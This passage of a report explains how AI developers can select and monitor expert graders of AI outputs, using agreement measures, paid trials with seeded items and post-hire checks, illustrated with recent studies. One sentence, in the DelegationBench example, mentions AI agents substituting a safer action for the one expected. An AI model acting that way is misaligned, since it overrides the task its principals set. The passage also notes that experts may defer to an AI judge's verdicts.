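The methods differ in what they need and in how they go wrong:

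| Measure | Data needed | What it detects | How it can be fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWS index | One grader who scores several cases at least twice | Erratic scoring and failure to tell cases apart | Steady use of an irrelevant cue; memory of earlier scores |
| Similarity to others | Several graders' verdicts on the same 20 to 30 cases | Departures from a majority that is usually right | Shared errors; rare flaws, if chance agreement is left in |
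| Consensus theory | At least three graders' verdicts on the same cases | Each grader's overall accuracy | Shared errors; unequal sensitivity and specificity, especially among weak graders |
| Dawid-Skene model | The same, with enough flawed cases to estimate both rates | Each grader's sensitivity and specificity | Shared errors; too few flawed cases |
| Item response model | Scores from many graders whose cases overlap | Each grader's reliability and severity | Shared errors; too little overlap |

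Cooke's weighting avoids the problem of shared errors because it scores experts against known answers. When known answers are scarce, a developer can use the agreement measures to decide which answers are worth checking. Xenia disagrees with Yusuf and Zoe on 34 answers and is right on 27 of them. An independent specialist who checked ten of the 34, chosen at random, would probably agree with Xenia on about eight.

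## Studies of experts who grade AI outputs

Researchers who ask experts to grade AI outputs seldom have a gold standard, so most report how much the experts agree. Many studies involve only two to five experts, and few compare experts' credentials and experience with their accuracy. A developer can therefore learn more from these studies about why qualified graders disagree than about which graders to hire.

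### Psychiatrists' ratings of mental health replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three board-certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which model wrote which reply. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness, potential harm and "boundaries" (how clear the reply was about the limits of an AI).

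The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise it only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could do great harm, and least about replies on ADHD.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and usually passed it if it couldn't, so A gave the highest ratings (4.19 on average). B, whose ratings averaged 3.76, wanted replies that would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C gave the lowest ratings (3.64 on average) and thought the right reply depended on the person's culture and circumstances, which the AI couldn't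 know.

The experts differed most over boundaries. C gave a high mark only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the replies that A gave a 4 for boundaries.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that their disagreement isn't measurement error. The boundaries ratings support this well. The evidence is weaker for the other qualities because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have given the same reply a different rating the second time. The interviews can't settle this, since someone can describe a clear approach and still apply it inconsistently.

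The harm ratings are also hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as a sign of danger. C's averages on the two harm scales were 4.73 and 4.78. If 5 meant harmless, C found nearly all the replies safe, and the correlations for harm may be low partly because the replies differed so little in harmfulness.

Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients, so some of their disagreement about AI replies presumably comes from psychiatry itself. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

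### What an agreement figure depends on

In *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored two sets of 50 AI outputs and agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists did, with intraclass correlations of 0.912 and 0.853. The specialists may share a clearer standard, but the coefficient also rises when the outputs differ widely, as they would if some were harmless and others dangerous.

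High agreement between reviewers can mean very little when they pass nearly everything. For *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers judged whether 200 actions by AI agents were correct, and agreed on 95.5 per cent of them. But one reviewer marked 197 actions correct and the other 192, so they would have agreed on about 94.6 per cent by chance, and kappa was only 0.17. In all 191 cases where they agreed, both marked the action correct, because one reviewer called doubtful actions "uncertain" and the other called them "incorrect". They also differed over how to judge an AI that substitutes a safer action for the expected one.

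How ties are counted can change the agreement rate just as much. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts through a freelance site to compare long AI-written reports on computer science questions. For each question, two experts ranked the same three reports, and they agreed on 55.0 per cent of the pairs of reports. A pair counted as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other didn't.

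With a more lenient rule for ties, agreement rises to 82.9 per cent. The paper describes this rule as giving half credit, but half credit couldn't raise the figure above 77.5 per cent, so the rule presumably gave full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17 per cent of pairs. Agreement also rose when Hwang and colleagues kept only three AI systems of clearly different quality. A developer should check how easy a benchmark's comparisons were before relying on a high agreement figure.

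In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), graders chose their own criteria. Three experienced graders of business school cases read the case, the question and the instructor's solution, and each wrote a rubric before seeing the AI's answer. All three graded the same ten answers. Two graders' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other in only 46.7 per cent of comparisons, and one answer got scores ranging from 0 to 100 per cent.

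For example, suppose the instructor's solution says that a firm should enter a new market, and the AI recommends waiting. A grader whose rubric covers only the case for entering would give the answer 0 per cent, while one whose rubric covers the market's size, the competitors and the costs could give it 100 per cent, even though both read it correctly.

The graders then saw the scores that an AI judge had given using its own rubric. They called 96 per cent of these scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, although only 40 per cent were within ten points of their own. So they accepted more than half of the scores despite a difference of more than ten points. Perhaps they thought several scores were defensible, or the AI judge's reasoning swayed them. Either way, an automatic grader can easily pass a test that asks experts whether its scores look acceptable.

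### Differing values and ordinary errors

A disagreement concerns values when two graders see the same things in an answer but want different things from it. Psychiatrists A and C could both tell whether a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, so reading it more closely would not have resolved their disagreement. The developer has to choose a standard. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought the reply deserved. Once the developer decides that a good reply must include the reminder, a grader who doesn't notice that it is missing has made an ordinary error.

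Some disagreements that seem to be about values are partly about facts. For example, B thinks a person who gets a cold reply may leave and not try again. Researchers could test that by following users, and the result might change A's mind about how much warmth matters.

A consistent gap between two graders doesn't show that they have different values. A scored higher than C in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in only 15 per cent, but a more generous grader with the same values would produce the same pattern. A rule that a grader can state and that predicts their scores on new answers would be better evidence. C could state a rule for boundaries that accounts for the scores C had already given, but it still needs to be tested on replies C hadn't seen.

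Unclear instructions also cause disagreement, and developers can do more about them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) studied this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using political texts instead of AI outputs. The three, all doctoral students, classified 100 texts for each of 14 tasks without discussing them. On one task, which concerned an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. After they wrote clearer definitions, with guidance for mixed cases, and classified the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64.

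Part of that rise may have come from the labelers writing the rules themselves and seeing the texts a second time. But most of the recent AI models tested also came closer to the human labels under the new rules, which suggests that the rules helped. Two of the weaker models did worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions as well.

More agreement doesn't always mean better judgments. If a rubric told graders to fail every doubtful answer, they would agree more often but reject some sound work. Nakamura and colleagues similarly warn against forcing unclear texts into a category.

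They also found that when the human coders disagreed about a text, the AI models tended to disagree too, and they attribute this to ambiguity in the texts or the rules. But people and models would also disagree on a hard question with a definite answer. A developer who finds disagreement on an item still has to work out whether to rewrite the instructions or look for a better grader.

Experts may also agree about an answer's qualities but weigh them differently. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, one expert's rankings mostly followed the reports' relevance and coverage, while another's gave more weight to relevance and citations. Scoring each quality separately and combining the scores with fixed weights would remove this source of disagreement. Separate scores also make it easier to check an AI judge. The AI judge's coverage scores matched experts' overall preferences in only 25 per cent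 of pairs, but matched their coverage ratings in 58 per cent.

### Seniority and knowledge of the topic

The largest comparison of senior and junior judges used research ideas instead of AI outputs. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced 120 recently published management articles to short pitches that left out the results, author names and journal. People sorted the pitches into four tiers of quality. Gong and colleagues counted a rating as correct if it matched the standing of the article's journal, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

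| | Journal editors and board members | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 174 |
| Ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of majority vote, without ties | 41.6% | 40.8% |

If the ratings are independent, chance would produce an individual gap this large about one time in twelve. The juniors had far more votes per pitch, which made their majority vote more accurate. But when Gong and colleagues drew random groups of juniors as small as the senior panels, the juniors' majority votes were about as accurate as the seniors'.

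Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy. But the study could have missed a real relationship, because each senior judge rated only eight pitches, so luck alone would typically move a judge's score by about 17 percentage points. With only 48 people, a factor would also need a correlation of about 0.28 with these noisy scores to be statistically significant.

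One senior judge got all eight pitches right. A judge with the group's average accuracy would do this about once in 3,400 attempts, so it probably wasn't just luck. The judge may have been skilled, or may have recognised some of the published articles.

Journal standing is an imperfect measure of a pitch's quality, and requiring an exact match makes the test stricter. A judge who ranked the pitches perfectly but put each one a tier too low would get only the bottom tier right, which is no better than guessing. Something like this seems to have happened to a lesser degree, since the senior judges agreed barely better than chance on exact tiers (a kappa of 0.047) but moderately on which pitches were better.

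Even so, AI models that Gong and colleagues had trained on thousands of earlier pitches and their journals' tiers were right 55 to 59 per cent of the time. The pitches therefore contained information about journal standing that the experts seem not to have used, much as Goldberg's psychologists didn't use all the information in patients' questionnaire scores. It isn't clear whether the models had learned to recognise good ideas or just the kind that leading journals publish.

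Hwang and colleagues compared an AI judge with experts at two levels of familiarity with the subject. Four of their five experts each judged reports on five questions in or near their own field. In a further round, all five each wrote five questions on subjects they knew intimately and judged the reports that answered them. The AI judge agreed with the experts' overall preferences on 65.0 per cent of pairs in the first case and 57.3 per cent in the second. Hwang and colleagues infer that the AI judges more like someone who knows the general area than like a specialist.

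With only 60 and 75 pairs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The questions and one of the AI systems had also changed. For one quality, the relevance of passages to the question, the AI judge agreed more with experts on their own subjects (54.7 per cent, compared with 43.3).

The experts then reviewed cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about relevance, and read its reasons. They insisted on their own verdict 15 to 17 per cent of the time in both rounds. Experts who knew the topic less well were more likely to switch to the AI's verdict, while those judging their own subjects more often called the difference subjective. Without a gold standard, we can't tell whether switching made the verdicts more or less accurate. Still, developers who show graders an AI's verdict should expect more of them to defer to it on work outside their specialty.

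Specialist knowledge made no clear difference in the study of political texts. Nakamura and colleagues asked five subject specialists to label some texts from two of the tasks. They found no systematic sign that the specialists disagreed with the three doctoral students more than the students disagreed with one another.

### Non-experts with an expert's rubric

If experts write the rubric, people with less training may be able to apply it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale at RAND, an American research organisation, in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 biology answers from an AI model. An AI grader used the same rubrics, and the researchers compared all the grades with the experts' average grade.

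The administrative assistants' grades on the essays were off by about 16 per cent of the scale. The AI grader's error was 3 percentage points smaller, a statistically significant difference. In biology, the non-experts' error was about 14 per cent and the AI grader's was 1.5 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures come from the most conservative analysis, which adjusts for differences between individual graders. A simple comparison of average errors in biology gave a larger and statistically significant gap, 18.7 per cent for the non-experts and 13.4 per cent for the AI.

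The biology rubrics gave each question its own list of up to 22 criteria, so the rubrics already contained much of the expertise. The answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and now old model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current models. The study is some evidence that non-experts and AI graders can apply a detailed rubric, but it doesn't show that they could write one. It also couldn't have shown anyone outperforming the experts, because an assistant who noticed a mistake in the experts' grades and graded correctly would have counted as wrong.

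An AI grader can also rank work much as experts do but score it higher. In *FUSE*, the AI judge's rankings correlated with those of the three safety specialists at 0.78 on one set of outputs and 0.63 on the other, but its scores averaged 24 and 18 points higher, respectively. A developer using a pass mark would need to correct for this difference.

### Whether the experts are right

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals and uses only judgments that the researchers said they felt strongly confident about. Estimated agreement among humans was 77 per cent. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, which is about the highest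 score that random guessing would be likely to produce on 92 pairs.

The human figure, which the paper's abstract calls an estimate of researchers' "accuracy", measures how well their choices matched other researchers' preferences, not whether they chose the proposal that led to better research. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead everyone to adopt the most persuasive person's view. Leaving out the less confident judgments removes many of the close calls, so agreement on ordinary proposals would probably be lower than 77 per cent. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

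Experts' accuracy is easier to check when the work has a definite answer. But an answer key written by experts may contain errors, which can lead a developer to reject the best graders. Suppose an answer key for 50 yes-or-no verdicts contains five mistakes. A perfect grader would score 90 per cent against it, while a grader who shared the key writer's misconceptions would score 100. When a strong grader or model disagrees with the key, the developer should have someone rework the problem before counting the disagreement as an error. This means repeating the steps of a calculation, but for a research proposal it could require doing the research.

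## How to select graders by trial

Most AI projects that recruit expert graders already test them in some way. Candidates for *Xpertbench* did a trial task under the same instructions as the real work, and reviewers sent weak attempts back for revision or rejected them. For *SIQA*, a benchmark of scientific images such as molecular structures and geometric diagrams, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 17 annotators by credentials and subject knowledge, then had them rate 30 images. Annotators could go on to score the benchmark only if their ranking of the images correlated above 0.8 with scores that senior annotators had agreed on. With only 30 images, an annotator whose long-run correlation was 0.85 would fail about one time in five.

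*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Its experts needed four years' experience and a strong CV, and had to get through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments on an uprising in Bangladesh, required annotators to reach a kappa of 0.65 in a qualifying round. The 14 who did the work had scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

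*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, set a ten-item test with a pass mark of about eight. All three PhD-level annotators passed, as did 24 of 33 crowd workers who took a simplified version. This is weak evidence that a doctorate helps, because three people with the crowd workers' pass rate would all pass 38 per cent of the time.

Neither *Xpertbench* nor *SIQA* reports whether people who did well on the entry test graded more accurately afterwards.

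### Does passing predict accurate work?

Companies that mark school and university tests have better evidence, because they mix answers with agreed scores into everyday marking. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) followed 1,329 people who marked short written answers for American school tests. Each had a four-year degree and had matched experts' scores on at least seven of ten answers in one of two qualifying sets. On the job, they gave 644,670 scores to hidden answers that experts had already scored.

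Markers who did better on the qualifying test were slightly more accurate later. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average error was about 0.16 points. It was 0.02 points larger among markers who, on the test, had given a 0 to an answer worth 2 or a 2 to an answer worth 0. Experience, higher degrees and a current teaching job made no difference. The test would probably predict accuracy better among all applicants, because these results cover only people who passed it.

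Selection matters even though differences between markers explained only 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, because any single score depends heavily on luck and on which answer is being marked. In the applicant pool imagined for the hiring studies, accuracy averaged 75 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 points. Differences between those applicants would explain about 3.4 per cent of the variation in single verdicts (0.08² divided by 0.75 × 0.25), yet over a year the best of them would make far fewer mistakes than the worst. Among the school markers, differences between answers explained 22 per cent of the variation, so a developer should give every applicant the same items.

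In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) asked 45 raters to score 75 essays as a test and then 100 more. Raters who did well on the test scored the later essays more accurately. Longer tests predicted accuracy better, but a ten-essay test gave 87 per cent of raters the same pass or fail result as the full test.

Ten items are enough to exclude most people who are guessing. With two possible verdicts and a pass mark of eight, a guesser passes 5 per cent of the time. But a short test is a poor way to find the best graders, because someone who is right on 80 per cent of items still passes 68 per cent of the time, while someone who is right on 90 per cent passes 93 per cent of the time.

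Training can partly replace experience if a test follows it. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016), people with little or no experience scored 20 essays and were told the correct score after each one. The 14 who were accurate enough then scored other essays, and their scores had similar statistical properties to those of 16 experienced raters.

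The strongest result is in forecasting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75 per cent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. But about a third of proven superforecasters scored below the test's 75th percentile, so an employer who hired only the top quarter would have rejected them.

### Setting up the trial

If the developer with 200 applicants runs a trial, it should first exclude people who couldn't understand the answers, for example by requiring a chemistry degree for chemistry. Stricter filters exclude good applicants too. If 20 of the 200 are excellent, and years of practice don't predict which ones, a ten-year minimum that half the applicants meet will leave only about ten of the excellent ones.

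A narrow subject match is more useful than a broad one. *Thomson* (2026) advises projects to match annotators to the task by sub-specialty, because a mismatch can end in "unresolvable disagreement".

The remaining applicants do a paid trial on real outputs from the model. *QuALITY* (2021) paid crowd workers $5 to take a qualifying test and another $5 if they passed. Applicants need practice with the rubric before the trial, or it will partly measure how quickly they learn the instructions. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) begins with ten practice responses that don't count, and the raters then discuss any scores that differ by two points or more.

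The outputs include 50 *seeded items*, which have known answers but look like the others. Half contain a planted error and half are sound, so an applicant who flags everything gets only 25 right. If the overall pass mark is 43, the developer can also require at least 20 correct verdicts in each half. This would fail someone who reaches 43 by approving all 25 sound answers but catching only 18 of the flawed ones.

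Some trial items might have no right verdict. The test in *QuALITY* had ten questions about a 3,000-word passage. Two were deliberately ambiguous, and workers had to spot at least one of them. Only 45 of 148 workers passed. Graders need the same skill to notice when an answer depends on a fact the question left out.

Applicants grade ten of the answers again some days later, with names, figures and layout changed to make them harder to recognise. These hidden repeats also supply the second scores that the CWS index needs. If errors are random, an applicant who is right 90 per cent of the time will reverse about 18 per cent of verdicts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and one who is right 80 per cent of the time will reverse about 32 per cent. Over ten repeats, that is about two reversals compared with three, which is too small a difference to rank applicants.

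Giving applicants the same item twice can help show why they missed an error. Someone who misses it both times probably doesn't know the chemistry. Someone who catches it only once was probably careless and might do better in shorter sessions.

Applicants should give written reasons for their verdicts and say where the error is. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tested Russian-language models, supervisors read applicants' comments when a score didn't match the reference score. The developer should also read the reasons for correct verdicts. If an applicant fails a chemical synthesis for its clumsy wording and never mentions the impossible reaction in step four, the verdict is right by luck. Whoever reads the reasons shouldn't see the applicant's CV.

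Finally, the developer writes down how the parts will combine before anyone takes the trial. Otherwise it is tempting to excuse a weak score from someone with an impressive career. The rule also has to suit the amount of data. *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car adverts, had a rule for removing annotators who agreed poorly with both an AI model and their peers, but it flagged nobody because few annotators had been compared with their peers. The researchers then departed from the rule and removed two annotators for poor agreement with the AI alone. A manual review found that both had misread the task, so the decision was probably right, but a dry run on invented scores would have exposed the problem with the rule sooner.

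### Making items when the truth is costly

The cheapest way to make test items with known errors is to alter correct work. Someone takes a sound derivation, changes one step and carries the change through the later steps, so that graders can't find the error just by spotting an inconsistency. A second person then checks that the original was sound and that the change makes the answer wrong, because some changes don't.

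Planted errors may differ from the ones an AI makes, so the developer should also collect the model's own mistakes on problems with known solutions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) did this with AI answers to 40 competition-level maths problems, which 19 undergraduates judged. An AI can reach the right final number through bad reasoning, so someone still has to check the working before counting an answer as sound.

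Other items can come from forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and determine the outcomes several months later. A developer could also save its model's predictions about experiments until the results come in. However, a single outcome is a poor way to judge a forecast. If a memo gives a product an 80 per cent chance of success and the product fails, the memo may still have been right. The developer would therefore need many forecasts, and would have to check that applicants didn't already know the results.

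The most trustworthy test items are answers that proof-checking software or a laboratory experiment has confirmed or refuted. If 200 applicants take the test, a $5,000 experiment for one item costs only $25 per applicant.

Some work, such as the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues used, can be checked only against expert opinion. Items like these measure how closely an applicant agrees with the experts, so the developer should score them separately.

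### What a pass is worth

Suppose one applicant in ten is right 90 per cent of the time and the rest are right 80 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives each group's chance of passing:

| Test | 90% accurate | 80% accurate | Share of those passing who are 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, pass mark 43 | 88% | 19% | 34% |
| Two such tests, both passed | 77% | 4% | 70% |
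| 100 items, pass mark 88 | 80% | 3% | 78% |

Of the 200 applicants, 20 are in the better group, and about 18 of them pass a single test. About 34 of the 180 applicants in the weaker group also pass, so about two-thirds of those who pass are not the ones the developer wanted.

A second test with new items leaves about 22 people, 15 of them in the better group. The single test of 100 items does slightly better but requires 20,000 verdicts. The two-stage version requires about 12,600, because only 52 people take the second test.

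Allowing retakes has the opposite effect. The school markers had to pass only one of two qualifying sets. If we ignore the rule about large errors, a marker who matched the experts 60 per cent of the time would have a 38 per cent chance of getting at least seven out of ten on a given set, but a 62 per cent chance of doing so on at least one of the two.

### Why the top scorers slip back

Real applicants don't come in two types, and the developer may prefer to hire the twenty highest scorers. These hires will almost certainly do worse on the job than in the trial. This *regression to the mean* happens because people with extreme scores usually had some luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test.

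The size of the drop depends on how much of the spread in scores is due to luck. In the pool with an average accuracy of 75 per cent and a standard deviation of 8 points, luck on 50 items adds a standard deviation of about 6 points. The variances are 64 and about 36, so real differences in accuracy account for about 64 per cent of the variance in scores. The top 20 of 200 graders would average about 92.5 per cent in the trial, 17.5 points above the mean, but their true average would be about 86 per cent (75 + 0.64 × 17.5).

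Twenty graders who average 86 per cent would still be an excellent result. That average implies a validity of 0.8 (the square root of 0.64), far above the 0.33 for work samples in hiring research. The validity is this high because the calculation assumes that the test items represent the job perfectly and that people work just as carefully once they are hired. A test of 100 items would raise the true average only to about 87 per cent.

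Top forecasters lost less of their advantage than researchers expected. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years, over hundreds of questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70 per cent stayed in the top group from one year to the next. The organisers had put them in elite teams, which may have helped, so graders who work alone may not stay as accurate.

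### How a trial can go wrong

**Wrong answer keys.** If the key is wrong on three of the 50 items, the 90 per cent grader's chance of passing drops from 88 to 54 per cent. The weaker grader's chance drops too, but the developer now rejects nearly half of the graders it wants. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends inspecting the cases where a model and the key disagree. The developer can also inspect the items where its strongest applicants disagree with the key, because their written reasons may reveal the mistake. It should then correct the key and rescore everyone.

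**Answer keys that reward conformity.** In Li and colleagues' test, an annotator who noticed a fault that the senior annotators had missed would have lost marks. The AI models they tested matched expert ratings well but did much worse on questions about the science in the images, and extra training improved their ratings more than their understanding. People may likewise learn to match expert ratings without understanding the images as experts do.

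*Needle in a Haystack* (2022) kept 12 of 200 crowd workers after a two-step test, and on a longer task those 12 agreed with one another more than experts did. Their agreement is good evidence that they shared a standard, but much weaker evidence that they were accurate. To avoid selecting graders who merely conform, a developer can include in the test a few items that its senior staff first got wrong and that a proof or experiment later settled.

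If a grader who would normally get 80 per cent of items right has seen the answers to ten of the 50 items, their chance of passing rises from 19 to 44 per cent. The developer should keep the second test secret, retire items regularly and suspect a leak if old items suddenly become easier than new ones.

**Applicants who use AI.** Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors training OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. An internal document tells the people who check contractors' work not to use AI detection tools because "they are not reliable." Checkers look instead for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, both of which a careful cheat can avoid.

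Better test items would help more than trying to detect applicants' use of AI. The developer can run every seeded item through the leading models and keep plenty of errors that they miss, so that an applicant who copies a model's verdicts will fail. It can also call applicants and ask them to explain two or three verdicts. A developer could openly allow AI help, which might make some graders more accurate, but their mistakes would then tend to match those of the model they are grading.

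The person who passed the trial may not be the person who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in verified accounts on AI training platforms that lets workers in India or the Philippines earn European or American pay. Identity checks at the start of a session would make this harder.

Skill in one subfield doesn't always carry over to another. Knowing polymers won't help a chemist much with proteins. The developer should set separate trial items for each subfield and assign graders only to the subfields they have passed. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020), crowd workers who had passed a test on one small task were also more accurate on a different one. But such tests may mostly screen out people who aren't paying attention, which would help with any task.

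At $100 an hour, the two-stage trial would cost about $1.26 million if each answer took an hour to grade. *GDPval* reports that experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. The total is less than a third of what Mercor was paying its experts each day in August 2026, but it is too expensive for a small project. Using excerpts that take ten minutes to grade in both stages would reduce it to about $210,000. However, excerpts can't show whether a grader still reads carefully late in a long answer, so the second stage, which has far fewer people, should use full answers.

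### Checks after hiring

Seeded items, which are answers with known scores hidden among the ordinary work, remain useful after graders are hired. They made up 5 per cent of the school markers' work, and a second person independently scored another 15 per cent of the answers. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* used 2 per cent seeded items. Those rates suit people who mark hundreds of short answers a day. But at 5 per cent, a grader who judges 40 long answers a week would see two seeded items a week and take 25 weeks to reach 50. A developer could start new graders at 20 per cent and reduce the rate later.

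One reason to keep checking graders is *rater drift*, a change in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019, *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*). The school markers didn't become less accurate as a group, but each marker's accuracy varied a good deal from day to day, and evening shifts were slightly less accurate than day shifts.

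A grader's motivation can also change. One contractor told Cox about choosing between AI outputs at random, or deliberately picking the worst. An entrance test wouldn't catch this, but a month of seeded items should.

A good grader can still have a bad month. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of getting 15 or fewer of 20 seeded items right. If a developer had twenty such graders and dismissed anyone who scored that low, it would lose almost one good grader a month. In the Bangladesh study, annotators who fell below the standard stopped work, retrained on the cases they found ambiguous and qualified again before resuming. The researchers also reviewed the labels from the affected batches.

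Agreement between graders can supplement the seeded items. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene model to remove several weak annotators between two rounds of work. Before removing graders this way, a developer should check the disputed answers for errors that graders share.

The developer can also use these later scores to check whether its trial works, by correlating trial results with accuracy on the job. The correlation will look too weak if the developer hired only high scorers. Hiring a few people who scored just below the cutoff, and having someone else check their work, would give a fairer estimate.

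### When credentials should still weigh heavily

A credential matters more when it raises the share of good graders in the pool. If the share of people who are right 90 per cent of the time is 30 per cent among those with a certain fellowship, instead of 10 per cent, then about 66 per cent of those who pass a single 50-item test will be that accurate. That is nearly as good as adding a second test for everyone. Credentials that involve training or examination on the same task, like the fellowship in breast imaging, are the most likely to raise the share of good graders. A credential for good service in general may not raise it. In the 2020 crowd-work study, holders of a platform's "Masters" qualification had the lowest accuracy of any group on the harder task.

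The law may require a licensed professional to sign off on the work. If the developer has too little time for a trial, or no trustworthy items to use in one, the best evidence available is a candidate's training, recent work on similar cases and performance in a structured interview.

Credentials also deserve more weight when errors are rare and dangerous, because a trial of ordinary length can't measure very low error rates. If a trial includes 50 answers containing a lethal drug dose, a grader who misses 3 per cent of such answers still has more than a one in five chance of catching them all. For that work, a developer should require clinical training as well as a good score, and have a second qualified person read every answer.
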